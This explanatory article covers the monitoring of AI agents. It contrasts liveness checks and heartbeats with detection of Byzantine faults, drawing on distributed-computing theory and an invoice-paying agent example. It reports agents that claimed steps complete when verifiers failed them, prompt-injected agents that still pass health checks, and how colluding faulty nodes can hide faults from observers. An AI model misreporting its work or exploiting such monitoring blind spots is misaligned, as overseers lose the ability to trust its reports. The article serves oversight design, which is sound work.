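# Why liveness checks catch crashed AI agents but not misbehaving ones

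## Crashes, misbehaviour and what a liveness check observes

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. It may edit code, send e-mail or move money, and it may run for hours without a person reading each step. Operators therefore attach monitors, which observe an agent while it runs and give a verdict on it. The simplest monitor is a liveness check, which tests whether a process still responds. Operators adopted it from ordinary server software, where it finds programs that have stopped so that they can be restarted.

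An agent can also go wrong without stopping. Distributed computing, the study of machines that work together by exchanging messages, has separate terms for these failures. A machine that halts permanently has a crash fault, while one that departs from its prescribed behaviour in any way has a Byzantine fault, named after the treacherous generals in a 1982 paper. Researchers have proved many results about which faults can be detected and what resources detection requires, and some of this work applies to AI agents.

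Suppose an agent pays a company's supplier invoices. Every 10 seconds, a monitor sends it a ping, a short request that only needs a reply, and declares it dead after three missed pings. If the process dies, the operator finds out in well under a minute. If the agent instead misreads a column in the supplier file and pays the wrong accounts for a week, it still passes every check, because it answers all 60,480 of that week's pings on time.

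### What a ping measures

With a ping or health probe, the monitor sends a request and the agent replies. A heartbeat is a message that the agent sends unprompted, at fixed intervals, to show that it is running. In both cases the monitor infers a failure when it receives no message, so somebody has to choose a timeout, which is how long the monitor waits before treating the agent as dead. Blanton's lecture slides, *Failure and Failure Detection* (2026), use a timeout of three heartbeat periods and explain that a short timeout detects dead processes sooner, while a long one raises fewer false alarms about slow processes.

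The invoice agent's settings are the defaults in Kubernetes, software for running programs across many machines. According to Kubernetes' *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes*, the software sends a probe every 10 seconds, waits 1 second for a reply, and restarts the program after three failures in a row. If an agent crashes just after answering a probe, it misses the next three, and the restart begins about 31 seconds after the crash.

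A liveness probe requires very little of a program to count it as alive. A probe over HTTP, the protocol of the web, succeeds if the reply has a status code from 200 to 399, whatever text the reply contains. A probe over TCP, the lower-level connection protocol, succeeds if the port is open, even if the program closes the connection at once. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) lists bad plans returned with HTTP code 200, the code for success, among the failures peculiar to agents. Cloud engineers already had a term, gray failure, for a component that passes its health checks while its users see it failing.

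It also matters which part of the program replies. If a small web server answers the pings while the language model works in a separate thread, the ping tests only the web server. The Kubernetes documentation lists deadlock, in which a program runs but cannot make progress, as a typical problem for a liveness probe to catch, but the probe catches it only if the deadlock also blocks whatever answers. Kubernetes also lets a probe run any command inside the container, so an operator could have it compare the last hour's payments with the approved invoices. That would find payments to the wrong accounts, but only because of the comparison, and somebody would first have to specify which payments are right.

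*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposes heartbeats designed for AI agents. Existing health checks test only whether a process is alive and ready. An agent can pass them when it has used up its budget or is waiting for a person's approval. A hung agent looks the same as a slow one. An agent controlled by a prompt injection, meaning hostile instructions hidden in text that it reads, keeps communicating with its peers as before. Because a heartbeat can reveal that an agent has gone silent but not that it is misbehaving, the protocol also accepts reports from operators and from guardrails, which are programs that screen what agents do, and lets some of those reports override the agent's own.

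*Multi-step SWE* (2026), a study of coding agents that build on their own earlier code, gives little reason to expect that finer timing, or asking the agent how the work went, would close part of the gap. Failed sessions lasted about as long as passing ones, with a median duration ratio of 1.05 where the same model had both outcomes on the same step. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported the step complete and named no shortcoming. When an agent made such a report, the independent verifier still failed the step 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps. These reports were more informative from some models than from others. Claude Opus 5.5's failure rate was 43% across all steps and 26% when it made such a report, while Grok 4.7's rates were 86% and 82%. The agents were all responding normally, though the absolute rates on these hard programming tasks would not transfer to paying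 invoices.

### Types of fault

In *The Fault Detection Problem*, Haeberlen and Kuznetsov define a faulty node relative to the algorithm assigned to it. A node is any participant in the system, whether an agent, a server or a monitor. It is correct if its outputs are those its algorithm produces from its inputs and current state, and faulty otherwise. The same payment can therefore be correct under one set of instructions and a fault under another.

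A crash is the mildest kind of fault. In *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, Chandra and Toueg describe a process that works correctly until it stops early and does not recover. Real processes often come back, and Blanton notes that this is frequently harder to handle, because a process may pause and resume, or restart without some or all of its memory. Restarting, the standard remedy for a crash, can therefore cause misbehaviour. For example, an invoice agent that restarts without its record of the morning's payments may make them again.

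An omission fault occurs when a node fails to send a message that a correct node would send. For example, the invoice agent might pay every supplier but one. A ping reveals an omission fault only if the missing message is the reply to the ping. A commission fault occurs when a node sends a message that no correct node would send, such as a payment order for an account that appears on no invoice.

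"Byzantine" covers all of these and anything else a node might do. The word still suggests treason because *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, the 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease that introduced it, described faulty nodes as traitors, but the definition doesn't require malice. The paper covers "random malfunction" as well as "malicious intelligence", so a misread column in a supplier file qualifies as much as a stolen password. Its closing pages also state the assumption on which every liveness check depends, that "a computer may fail to respond but will never respond incorrectly". Engineers often assume this because it makes systems cheaper, but Lamport and his co-authors warned against assuming it where reliability has to be extremely high.

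Recent work on language models counts both honest error and malice as Byzantine faults. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) divides Byzantine agents into adversarial ones and faulty ones, which follow the protocol but give wrong answers through internal error or limited ability. The other agents cannot tell which kind they face. By Haeberlen and Kuznetsov's definition, however, a node that follows its algorithm is correct, whatever it outputs. An honest agent that makes a mistake is therefore faulty if its specification prescribes a result, but correct if it prescribes only a procedure. The choice seldom matters for a conventional program, because the procedure determines the result. A language model given the same invoice twice may act differently each time, so the operator of the invoice agent has to prescribe the result, which is a single payment of the right amount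 to the account on the approved invoice.

Some authors use "Byzantine" more narrowly. Blanton reserves it for a process that shows different failures to different observers, and classes an ordinary wrong reply as a "response" failure. The narrow sense is also called equivocation, which means sending different nodes different messages when all should get the same one. In the story of the generals, a treacherous commander equivocates by ordering one lieutenant to attack and the other to retreat. The invoice agent would equivocate if it sent the treasurer one list of the day's payments and the auditor another. If it sent both of them the same false list, that would be a commission fault without equivocation, and comparing the two copies would not reveal it.

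### How many nodes, which signatures, what delays

Theorems about faults usually assume that at most *f* of *n* nodes are faulty and that nobody knows which ones. If more than *f* nodes are faulty, the guarantee no longer applies.

Many of these theorems also depend on whether nodes sign their messages. A signature lets anyone verify who wrote a message and that nobody has altered it since. Without signatures, a lieutenant who hears "attack" from the commander, and hears from a colleague that the commander said "retreat", cannot tell which of the two is lying. With signatures, the lieutenants can compare their orders, and two contradictory orders signed by the commander show that the commander lied. The cause of a fault does matter here. Lamport and colleagues showed that multiplying by a secret number is enough to stop a randomly malfunctioning machine from producing a valid signature by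 accident, but stopping an intelligent forger requires cryptography. A valid signature does not show that a message is correct, so the invoice agent can still sign a payment to the wrong account.

Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a research blog, describes the three usual models of message delay. In a synchronous system, every message arrives within a known time Δ. In an asynchronous system, every message arrives eventually, with no limit on how long it takes. A partially synchronous system behaves asynchronously until an unknown moment, the global stabilization time (GST), and synchronously afterwards, though no node can tell that GST has passed. A message sent at time *x* therefore arrives by Δ + max(*x*, GST).

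The consensus problem, in which all correct nodes must settle on one value, shows most clearly how much this matters. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) lists earlier results alongside its own, which cover the partially synchronous case. The table gives the smallest number of nodes, *n*, that can withstand *f* faults; "no minimum" means that agreement holds however many nodes fail.

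| Type of fault | Synchronous | Partially synchronous | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | no minimum | 2*f* + 1 | impossible |
| Omission | no minimum | 2*f* + 1 | impossible |
| Byzantine, signed messages | no minimum | 3*f* + 1 | impossible |
| Byzantine, unsigned messages | 3*f* + 1 | 3*f* + 1 | impossible |

The last column holds even for a single crash. Without a limit on delay, a node cannot tell a crashed peer from one that is "only 'very slow'", as Chandra and Toueg put it. They proposed failure detectors, modules that list the nodes to suspect, to get around this difficulty.

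Which timing model fits an AI agent depends on what the monitor is waiting for. A reply from a web server on the same network is close to synchronous. A reply that the language model has to compose is less so, because it may depend on an outside provider that slows down or limits requests. Decentralized Thoughts notes that a Δ of ten minutes may always hold but leads to very long waits, while a Δ of a tenth of a second will sometimes be too short. Dwork and colleagues pointed out that if the guess is too low, every node may soon count as faulty.

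### The two meanings of "liveness"

In the theory of programs, "liveness" has an older and different meaning. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, model one run of a program as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens. If a run violates it, the violation occurs at an identifiable point, and no continuation can repair it. A liveness property requires that some good thing eventually happens, and any partial run can still be continued in a way that satisfies it. They proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

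For the invoice agent, "never pay an account that is not on an approved invoice" is a safety property, and "pay every approved invoice eventually" is a liveness property. The ping tests neither. It tests whether the agent answers within one second, not whether it will eventually answer. A missed deadline is an identifiable bad thing, so by Alpern and Schneider's definitions the requirement behind a liveness check is a safety property, though a rather weak one. They also list freedom from deadlock, the textbook target of a liveness probe, among their examples of safety.

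### Kinds of evidence

A proof covers every run of every system that meets its assumptions, including attacks that nobody has thought of, but language-model agents often do not meet those assumptions. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports groups of prompted agents that failed to agree even with *n* at or above 3*f* + 1, where classical theory guarantees that a working algorithm exists. This does not contradict the theorem, which applies to nodes that run the algorithm, because these agents were following a prompt. When the researchers wrapped the agents in a classical algorithm that filters the values they exchange, the agents reached agreement on networks in which every agent could reach every other.

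Engineers learn things from building a protocol that a proof leaves out, such as the resources needed to run it and whether its assumptions can hold on real machines. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov mention two protocols that have been built, PeerReview and SUNDR, which detect certain faults other than crashes. The status protocol of Gosmar and colleagues is still a draft, numbered 0.1. It is good evidence of what practitioners find missing in health checks, but it does not yet show how much misbehaviour its additions would catch.

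In a controlled experiment, researchers plant the faults, so they know which agents are faulty and can score the outcome. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) had groups of agents exchange proposals until they settled on a number, and found that a single Byzantine agent was enough to make the success rate collapse. Groups with no Byzantine agent also did worse when the prompt mentioned that one might be present. The agents ran on Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, which are small by the standards of late 2026, and stronger models may well behave differently. Experiments with planted faults also cover only the faults that someone thought of in advance.

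Field reports cover unplanned faults. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents in which one personal-assistant system failed silently for between 13 hours and 60 days while automated checks mostly kept passing. A person reading the output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures. Wu included only incidents with a silent phase, so the collection can't be used to estimate what share of all failures a liveness check misses. It also omits any failure that is still undetected.

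## How crash detectors work and why a responding agent passes them

Research on crash detection from the 1980s and 1990s shows that ping frequency and timeout length affect only how well a monitor can tell a stopped process from a slow one. More frequent pings or a shorter timeout therefore would not help an operator catch silent failures like those that Wu collected.

### A crashed node looks like a slow one

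*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee consensus in an asynchronous system if even one node may crash. The result holds even for an easy version of the task. Each node starts with a 0 or a 1, all nodes that decide must choose the same value, and only one node ever has to decide. Both outcomes must be possible, so a protocol cannot simply always choose 0. Every message arrives intact and exactly once, although it may take arbitrarily long, and no node sends false messages.

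Suppose three nodes vote on whether to release a payment. Two have voted, one for and one against, and nothing has come from the third. If the third node has crashed, the others will wait forever for its vote. But if they refuse the payment without it, the third node may only have been slow, and may have seen both votes, added its own in favour and released the money. However long they wait, the others can't tell whether it has crashed or is slow, because an asynchronous system puts no limit on delay.

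The proof calls a state of the whole system "bivalent" if both outcomes are still reachable from it. Some starting state must be bivalent. If none were, we could line up the starting states so that each differs from the next in a single node's input, and somewhere in the line a state that always leads to 0 would be next to one that always leads to 1. If the node whose input differs crashes before it does anything, the remaining nodes behave the same way from both starts and reach the same decision, which is a contradiction.

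From a bivalent state, it is also always possible to deliver any waiting message, if necessary after some others, and reach another bivalent state. Otherwise the outcome would at some point depend on which of two steps a particular node took next. If that node stopped responding at that point, the others would have to decide without it, but its next step, whenever it came, could still lead to either outcome. By repeating such deliveries for ever, Fischer and colleagues constructed a run in which every node keeps working and every message arrives, but no node decides. This can happen without a crash because the protocol must allow for one, and so cannot simply wait to hear from every node.

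Fischer and colleagues left open the possibility of reaching consensus in practice, and called for more realistic assumptions about timing and weaker requirements, such as a decision with probability 1. They also gave a protocol that works if a majority of nodes are alive at the start and none dies later, so the difficulty lies in crashes that happen midway. *Byzantine Consensus in Asynchronous Message-Passing Systems*, a survey by Correia, Veronese and colleagues (2010), describes the usual compromise in later algorithms. If the timing assumptions fail, the nodes may never reach a decision, but any decisions they do reach will agree.

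### Completeness and accuracy

The failure detectors of Chandra and Toueg (1996) are another way around the result. Each node has a detector module, which may add a node to its list of suspects by mistake and remove it later. Chandra and Toueg specified these modules by two properties and left the implementation open.

Completeness describes which crashes a detector must find. Under strong completeness, every correct node eventually suspects every crashed node permanently. Weak completeness requires this of only one correct node, which may differ from crash to crash. A weakly complete detector is easy to make strongly complete by having the nodes regularly send each other their lists of suspects. Each node adds the suspects it hears about and removes a node from its list when it receives a message from that node. Because a crashed node sends no messages, it eventually ends up on every correct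 node's list and stays there.

A detector that suspects every node is complete but useless, so a detector also needs accuracy, which limits false suspicions. Chandra and Toueg defined four grades of accuracy. Larrea, Fernández and Arévalo (2004), in *On the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors in Partially Synchronous Systems*, worked out which grades a detector can achieve under partial synchrony. The last column of the table gives the number of crashes, out of *n* nodes, that consensus can survive with a strongly complete detector of each grade in an otherwise asynchronous system.

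| Accuracy | Requirement | Achievable under partial synchrony | Crashes survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | nobody suspects a node before it crashes | no | up to *n* − 1 |
| Weak | nobody ever suspects one particular correct node | no | up to *n* − 1 |
| Eventual strong | after some time, no correct node suspects another | yes | fewer than half |
| Eventual weak | after some time, no correct node suspects one particular correct node | yes | fewer than half |

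The upper two grades are out of reach because the network can delay all messages from a healthy node until another node suspects it. Some node eventually must, since the silent node might have crashed. The network can then deliver the delayed messages and do the same to each remaining node in turn. By the time the network settles down, every node has been wrongly suspected at least once, though none has crashed.

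The lowest grade allows a detector to keep making mistakes forever. In a group of five healthy nodes, it may repeatedly suspect and clear four of them, as long as everyone eventually stops suspecting the fifth. This is enough for consensus because the nodes take turns as coordinator. A coordinator proposes a value, which becomes final only when a majority accepts it. Any two majorities share at least one node, so a later coordinator learns of any value that may already be final and has to propose it again, which prevents conflicting decisions. If nodes wrongly suspect the coordinator, they lose some time and move on to the next one. Eventually the node that nobody suspects becomes coordinator, and its proposal becomes final.

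### What timeouts achieve

Chandra and Toueg also showed how to use heartbeats to build a detector with eventual strong accuracy. Every node regularly sends an "I am alive" message to all the others. If nothing arrives from a node within the timeout, the receiver suspects it. If a heartbeat arrives later, the receiver stops suspecting the node and lengthens its timeout for that node by one unit.

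The proof assumes partial synchrony. A crashed node stops sending, so every correct node eventually times out on it and never clears it. A receiver can time out on a healthy node only finitely many times, because each mistake lengthens the timeout, and enough mistakes would make it exceed the longest possible gap between heartbeats once the network has settled. After that, the receiver could not time out on the node again. If the timeout starts at 30 seconds and grows by 1 second per mistake, and the longest gap is 45 seconds, there are at most about 15 false alarms after the network settles. The proof fails in a fully asynchronous system because the gap between heartbeats has no upper limit.

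How long a detector should wait before suspecting a crash depends on what happens to the suspected process. Isis, an early toolkit for fault-tolerant programs, expelled any process that its detector suspected, which in effect forced the process to crash and made the detector appear to be right every time. But a premature timeout removed a healthy process, so Isis had to set its timeouts near the worst case, at more than 10 seconds in the version that Chandra and Toueg described. Chandra and Toueg's own detectors only give hints, so their timeouts could be set near the average. Dwork and colleagues pointed out that late and lost messages are typically much more common than failed processors, and that anyone who treats them alike will drastically overestimate the number of faults. A Kubernetes liveness probe resembles Isis because the restart it triggers kills a program that may only have been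 slow. It could restart the invoice agent halfway through a payment.

### Why heartbeats miss misbehaviour

Chandra and Toueg defined a detector entirely in terms of crashes. A failure pattern *F*(*t*) is the set of nodes that have crashed by time *t*, and a correct node is one that never enters this set. A node that keeps running and pays the wrong accounts therefore counts as correct, and a detector with strong accuracy must never suspect it. They also discuss a property they call repentance. If a node suspects another, sends it an inquiry and gets a reply, then the other node had not crashed, and the detector must clear it. This rule is sound for crashes, but it would also clear the misbehaving invoice agent every 10 seconds.

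One might still hope to find misbehaviour by analysing heartbeats more cleverly. A short argument rules this out. Let *h*(*t*) be the record of all heartbeat arrival times up to time *t*, and suppose that the monitor's verdict depends only on *h*(*t*). Consider two runs of the invoice agent:

- In run A, the agent pays every invoice correctly.
- In run B, the agent pays the wrong accounts, and its heartbeats arrive at exactly the same times as in run A.

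Since *h*(*t*) is the same in both runs at every moment, the monitor's verdict is too. If the monitor is complete with respect to misbehaviour, its verdict in run B must eventually become "faulty" and stay so. If it has even eventual strong accuracy, its verdict in run A must eventually become "not faulty" and stay so. The monitor therefore cannot have both properties.

Making the monitor's verdict partly random doesn't help either. Each verdict still has the same probability in both runs, so the monitor's chance of catching the agent in run B equals its chance of a false alarm in run A. The argument also holds for any heartbeat interval, timeout and method of analysis, from a simple counter of missed pings to a neural network trained on years of arrival times.

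The argument requires that a run like B be possible. For Byzantine faults it always is, because a node that may do anything may also send heartbeats on time. An accidental fault could in principle disturb the timing, which a monitor could then use as statistical evidence. But reading the wrong column of a supplier file takes no longer than reading the right one. In *Multi-step SWE*, failed and successful sessions had similar durations, which suggests that much the same is true of harder work.

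Giving up completeness for misbehaviour leaves an ordinary crash detector, while giving up accuracy allows the monitor to raise the alarm about every agent. The useful change is to base the verdict on more than arrival times. If the monitor also receives the payment orders, runs A and B give it different records and the contradiction disappears. The contradiction returns whenever the richer record still omits the difference between the runs, for example if it includes the amounts but not the account numbers. The monitor also needs a description of what the agent should do to determine which of two differing records is right.

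### Detectors that know the protocol

A crash detector doesn't need such a description because a halted program looks the same whatever it was running. Kubernetes can restart an invoice agent and a video server by the same rule. *Tolerating Arbitrary Failures With State Machine Replication* (Doudou, Garbinato and Guerraoui, 2005) shows why other faults are different. In its example, one node runs a different protocol from all the others, and both protocols have been proved correct. To the others, the first node is faulty, although nothing is wrong with its program.

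Malkhi and Reiter (1997), in *Unreliable intrusion detection in distributed computations*, extended failure detectors to cover nodes that an intruder has corrupted. Their detectors may suspect correct nodes and miss corrupted ones, but they showed that consensus is still solvable if the detectors have certain properties. In their protocol, as Correia and colleagues describe it, a leader collects proposals, broadcasts one value and waits for acknowledgements, and the nodes replace a leader that their detector suspects. *A Time-Free Byzantine Failure Detector for Dynamic Networks*, by Greve, de Lima and colleagues, describes such a detector as finding the nodes that keep the algorithm from making progress. One example is a corrupted leader that answers every ping but never broadcasts a value. To detect this, a node has to know that the protocol has reached the stage where the leader is supposed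 to broadcast a value.

Doudou and colleagues defined this kind of silence precisely. A node is mute towards another, with respect to a given algorithm, if after some point the other node receives no more of that algorithm's messages from it. Every crashed node is mute, but so is a node that sends heartbeats on time and does none of its work. They write that such nodes "do not physically crash but they algorithmically crash", and even a perfect crash detector would not flag them.

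Their muteness detector uses the algorithm's own messages instead of heartbeats. At the start of each round, the algorithm gives the detector the set of nodes it needs messages from. Whenever one of the algorithm's messages arrives from a node, the algorithm reports that the node is not mute. If no such report comes before the timeout, the detector suspects the node. With at most *f* faulty nodes among more than 3*f*, the change to a new coordinator begins only when 2*f* + 1 nodes suspect the current one.

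A muteness detector's timeout is harder to set than a crash detector's. Both must allow for the network and the speed of the machines, but a muteness detector must also allow for the work the algorithm does between messages. Doudou and colleagues therefore lengthen the timeout from round to round, for instance by doubling it, and their proof requires it to outgrow the time a correct node may need to catch up. They exclude algorithms in which a longer timeout makes the nodes wait longer before sending, because the timeout and the wait could then keep lengthening each other. The approach also fails for any algorithm in which a correct node may fall silent for good, because completeness would require the detector to suspect that node even though accuracy could forbid it.

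This restriction would affect the invoice agent. On a day without invoices, it correctly sends no payment orders, so a detector that waits for one would raise a false alarm. The operator could have the agent send a "nothing to pay" message on such days, so that silence always means trouble. But the agent could send that message on a day with 40 invoices and still pass, because a muteness detector checks only the form of a message. Doudou and colleagues count any message with the right syntax, even if its content is wrong. They leave invalid and conflicting messages to the consensus algorithm, which requires nodes to justify what they send by attaching signed messages from others.

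*Byzantine Fault Detectors for Solving Consensus* (Kihlstrom, Moser and Melliar-Smith, 2003) extended the detector to cover more of these faults. Correia and colleagues report that it also finds invalid messages and equivocation. According to Greve and colleagues, such detection requires correct nodes to have a consistent view of what each node sent, which they can get from signatures or redundant copies, and a way to check that each message fits the algorithm. Neither helps if a faulty node changes the amount a user entered before passing it on, because the other nodes cannot detect the change.

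According to Correia and colleagues, a related design by Baldoni and colleagues, also from 2003, combines a muteness detector with a second detector that contains the knowledge of the protocol. The second detector is a finite-state automaton, a table of the states the protocol can be in and the messages that may follow in each. If a message fits no entry in the table, the detector identifies its sender as faulty. Correia and colleagues conclude from this line of work that no detector for Byzantine faults can be fully independent of the algorithm it serves, and that each catches only certain kinds of fault. When Haeberlen and Kuznetsov later set out to classify detectable faults in general, they wrote that very little was known about detecting faults other than crashes, and cited Kihlstrom and colleagues' paper as an exception.

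These detectors would not suit most AI agents well. A consensus protocol prescribes the few types of message a node may send in each round, but a language-model agent's instructions usually leave the order and number of its steps open. An automaton strict enough to catch the agent's wrong steps would therefore also reject many harmless ones. The detectors are practical for the few actions that have a fixed form and a checkable result, such as payment orders.

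### A heartbeat from inside the work loop

An agent's ping-answering thread can keep running after the part that does the work has stopped. Larrea and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that a process cannot crash independently of its detector module. An operator can come closer to that assumption by moving the heartbeat into the work loop, the code that repeatedly fetches an invoice, calls the language model and submits the payment. The loop then sends one heartbeat per pass or, in a stricter version, only after a completed payment.

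The table shows what each arrangement would catch on a day when invoices are waiting.

| What goes wrong | Heartbeat from a separate thread | One per pass of the loop | One per completed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole process crashes | caught | caught | caught |
| A call to the model never returns | missed | caught | caught |
| The agent retries a failing step for ever | missed | missed | caught |
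| The agent pays the wrong accounts | missed | missed | missed |

Catching the failures in the middle rows is useful, since an agent that hangs or repeats the same steps does no useful work while its separate thread keeps reporting. However, detection is slower. A small web server can answer within a second, but one pass of the agent's loop may include a long call to a language model. If a pass usually takes 20 seconds and occasionally takes 8 minutes, the timeout has to exceed 8 minutes, or the monitor will restart agents that are merely busy. The monitor then also takes more than 8 minutes to notice a hung call. Doudou and colleagues met this difficulty when they replaced heartbeats with the algorithm's own messages. An operator can reduce the problem by sending a heartbeat from each stage of the loop, with a separate timeout for the model call.

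The last row follows from the argument about runs A and B. An agent that reads the wrong column goes through the loop as often as one that reads the right column, and completes as many payments, so their heartbeats can arrive at the same times. Moving the heartbeat into the loop helps detect runs in which the loop stops, which used to look healthy, but it doesn't help detect a fault that leaves the loop running normally.

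The operator could also include a list of payments in each heartbeat. The monitor could then compare the list with the approved invoices, which would expose the misread column if the list gave the account numbers the agent actually used. However, the list is only as reliable as the code that writes it. If the language model composes it from memory, it may copy the account numbers from the invoices instead of the orders it sent. The bank's own record of the payments avoids this problem because it does not pass through the agent.

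## Which kinds of misbehaviour can be detected at all

A monitor that reads the invoice agent's payment orders can find faults that heartbeats do not reveal. But some misbehaviour would escape even a monitor with a copy of every message that the honest participants sent or received. In 2009, Haeberlen and Kuznetsov sorted all possible faults into four classes and proved that a general method can detect two of the classes and that no method can detect the other two.

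### Signed messages as evidence

In their model, nodes run deterministic algorithms and exchange signed messages in an asynchronous system. They can forward messages they receive with the original signatures intact. Each node also has a "terminal", which stands for any local input or output that other nodes cannot observe. If the invoice agent reads a web page and nobody else records the visit, the page is terminal input.

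Nodes find faults by ruling out possible runs of the system. When a node receives a message, it can discard every run in which nobody sent that message. If every remaining run has a faulty node in a particular group, that group must contain a faulty node. Correct nodes can pool what they know, but a faulty node can lie about what it saw. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov therefore accept only facts that a signed message can prove, which are that some node sent or received a particular message.

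They describe a fault using the algorithm *A*, the run *e*, a set *C* of correct observers and a set *S* of suspects, at least one of which is faulty. The two sets do not overlap, and some nodes may belong to neither. The accusation is most precise when *S* contains a single node and least precise when *S* contains every node outside *C*.

The detection problem is to find a general method that adds fault detection to any algorithm without changing what the algorithm does. Each correct node then repeatedly issues fault notifications listing the nodes it currently considers faulty. Completeness requires that, when a fault of the given class occurs, some correct node includes one of the suspects in every notification from some point on. Accuracy requires that no correct node lists another correct node forever, though it may list one repeatedly if it clears it each time. This is weaker than Chandra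 and Toueg's eventual strong accuracy, which is unattainable when delay has no limit. An optional third requirement, agreement, is that once one correct node lists a node permanently, all other correct nodes eventually do the same.

A node belongs in *C* only if it does its ordinary work and also carries out the duties that the method adds, such as forwarding the messages it receives. A node that does its ordinary work perfectly but does not share its records is outside *C*. The method does not have to detect this refusal, because otherwise every detector would need another detector to monitor it.

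### A sum that cannot be right

Haeberlen and Kuznetsov give an example with four nodes. F and H each send D a number from 1 to 10, and D adds the two numbers and reports the sum to K. One day K receives 23. Two numbers up to 10 cannot add up to more than 20, so at least one of D, F and H is faulty. But K would receive the same report in all of these runs:

| F sends | H sends | D reports | Faulty nodes |
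|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 23 | D |
| 18 | 5 | 23 | F |
| 7 | 16 | 23 | H |
| 12 | 5 | 23 | D and F |
| 7 | 38 | 23 | D and H |
| 11 | 12 | 23 | F and H |
| 81 | 19 | 23 | D, F and H |

The fourth row of the table shows what actually happened in the example. Because the table contains every possible combination of faulty nodes, K can't tell from the report alone which nodes are faulty or how many there are.

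A less extreme error is harder to notice. Suppose that F sends 7, H sends 5 and D reports 15. K has no reason to suspect anything, because 7 and 8 would also give 15. If F and H both show K what they sent, the three signed messages prove that D is faulty. If only H shares its 5, K still has no proof, because F could have sent 10. If D had reported 18, H's 5 would at least have shown that D or F was faulty, because F would have had to send 13.

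### The four classes

A fault is non-observable if everything the observers know fits a run in which every node is correct. It is ambiguous if they can tell that some node is faulty, but their evidence also fits a run in which all the suspects are correct and a different node is faulty. With an omission or commission fault, the observers can show that one of the suspects is faulty. They can show this for a commission fault from the messages that exist, but for an omission fault they must also rely on a message being missing.

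In the formal definitions, φ⁺ stands for the facts that the observers can prove from messages they sent or received, and φ± also includes the facts about messages they did not send or receive. π(*A*, *Z*, *X*) is the set of runs that fit the facts *Z* and in which every node in *X* follows *A*, while the remaining nodes may do anything. *N* is the set of all nodes.

| Class | π(*A*, φ±, *N*) | π(*A*, φ±, *C* ∪ *S*) | π(*A*, φ⁺, *C* ∪ *S*) | Example |
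|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-observable | not empty | not empty | not empty | D reports 15 for 7 + 5; *C* = {K}, *S* = {D} |
| Ambiguous | empty | not empty | not empty | D reports 23 for 12 + 5; *C* = {K}, *S* = {D} |
| Omission | empty | empty | not empty | D never reports; *C* = {F, H, K}, *S* = {D} |
| Commission | empty | empty | empty | D reports 15 for 7 + 5; *C* = {F, H, K}, *S* = {D} |

Each set contains the one to its left, because assuming fewer correct nodes or using fewer facts can only add possible runs. So if a set is non-empty, every set to its right is non-empty too. This leaves only these four patterns, so every fault belongs to exactly one class.

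The same wrong report of 15 appears in the top and bottom rows. Its class depends on what D did and on who observes and shares evidence.

### Why two classes are out of reach

The proof for non-observable faults extends the argument about runs A and B from arrival times to everything the observers can learn from messages. By definition, a non-observable fault has a matching good run, in which every node is correct and the observers have the same evidence. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov construct a bad run in which the fault occurs and all the nodes outside *C* work together to hide it. These nodes send the observers exactly the messages from the good run and commit the fault among themselves. Because the network may delay messages for any length of time, these nodes can also match the order in which messages reach the observers.

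Signatures are the main obstacle to this conspiracy, because a conspirator may need to pass on a message that an observer signed, and it cannot forge the observer's signature. The conspirators can get around this by forwarding such messages to each other, since one of them received the original.

The observers are deterministic and now receive the same messages in both runs, so they issue the same notifications. As with runs A and B, those notifications cannot satisfy both completeness and accuracy.

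For ambiguous faults, the proof compares a run in which a suspect is faulty with one in which all the suspects are correct and another node is faulty. For instance, a detector that always accused D when K received 23 would be wrong whenever F had sent 18 and D had added correctly. The remedy is to widen the set of suspects to *S* = {D, F, H}. The report of 23 is then a commission fault, and a detector can find at least one faulty node in the set, though not necessarily D.

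### How witnesses detect the other two

To detect commission faults, Haeberlen and Kuznetsov appoint *f* + 1 nodes as witnesses, where *f* is the largest number of nodes that may be faulty, so at least one witness is correct. Every correct node forwards each message it receives to all the witnesses. Nodes attach to their messages a full history of their own steps, including the signed messages they received. A witness looks for a history that the node's algorithm could not have produced, or for two conflicting histories from the same node. It can prove either fault with at most two signed messages, which any other node can check.

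In the sum example, D would have to attach the numbers it received to its report of 15. If it attaches F's signed 7 and H's signed 5, its addition is visibly wrong. D cannot change the 5 to an 8 without H's signature. If H agrees to sign an 8, D's report looks correct, but then H is colluding with D and is no longer among the observers.

An omission fault never yields a lasting proof of this kind, because the missing message may still be on its way. A witness checks whether the node's algorithm would allow it to stay silent after the messages it should have received. If not, the witness suspects the node until its next message arrives. A faulty node that never answers therefore remains under suspicion forever, which satisfies completeness. If a correct node is merely slow, the suspicion ends each time a message from it arrives.

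Detection needs *f* + 1 machines, far fewer than the 3*f* + 1 that Byzantine agreement usually requires. *TNIC* (2025), which describes a network card with trusted hardware, explains that detection needs fewer because it allows faults to happen and only reports them afterwards. A faulty machine might, for instance, cause correct ones to delete data permanently before the fault is reported. Likewise, proof that the invoice agent paid the wrong account may arrive after the money has gone.

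### What detection costs

Haeberlen and Kuznetsov count the messages that correct nodes must send, in the worst case, for each message of the original algorithm. For commission faults the count is *f* + 2, which is the original message plus a copy from its recipient to each of the *f* + 1 witnesses. For omission faults it is 3*f* + 4, because each witness adds three messages. The sender gives the witness a copy, the witness forwards it to the recipient, and the recipient confirms to the witness that it received the message. The witness has to forward the message because a faulty sender might only pretend to have sent it to the recipient, and the witness would then wrongly blame the recipient for not answering.

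Detecting commission faults takes no more messages when the correct nodes must agree, since one proof convinces every node. With omission faults, every message can lead to a suspicion that turns out to be groundless, and the correct nodes must keep each other informed each time. If half or more of the nodes may be faulty, this takes (*n* − 1)² messages: (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2) to spread the news among the nodes other than the suspect, and *n* − 1 to deliver the original message to the suspect.

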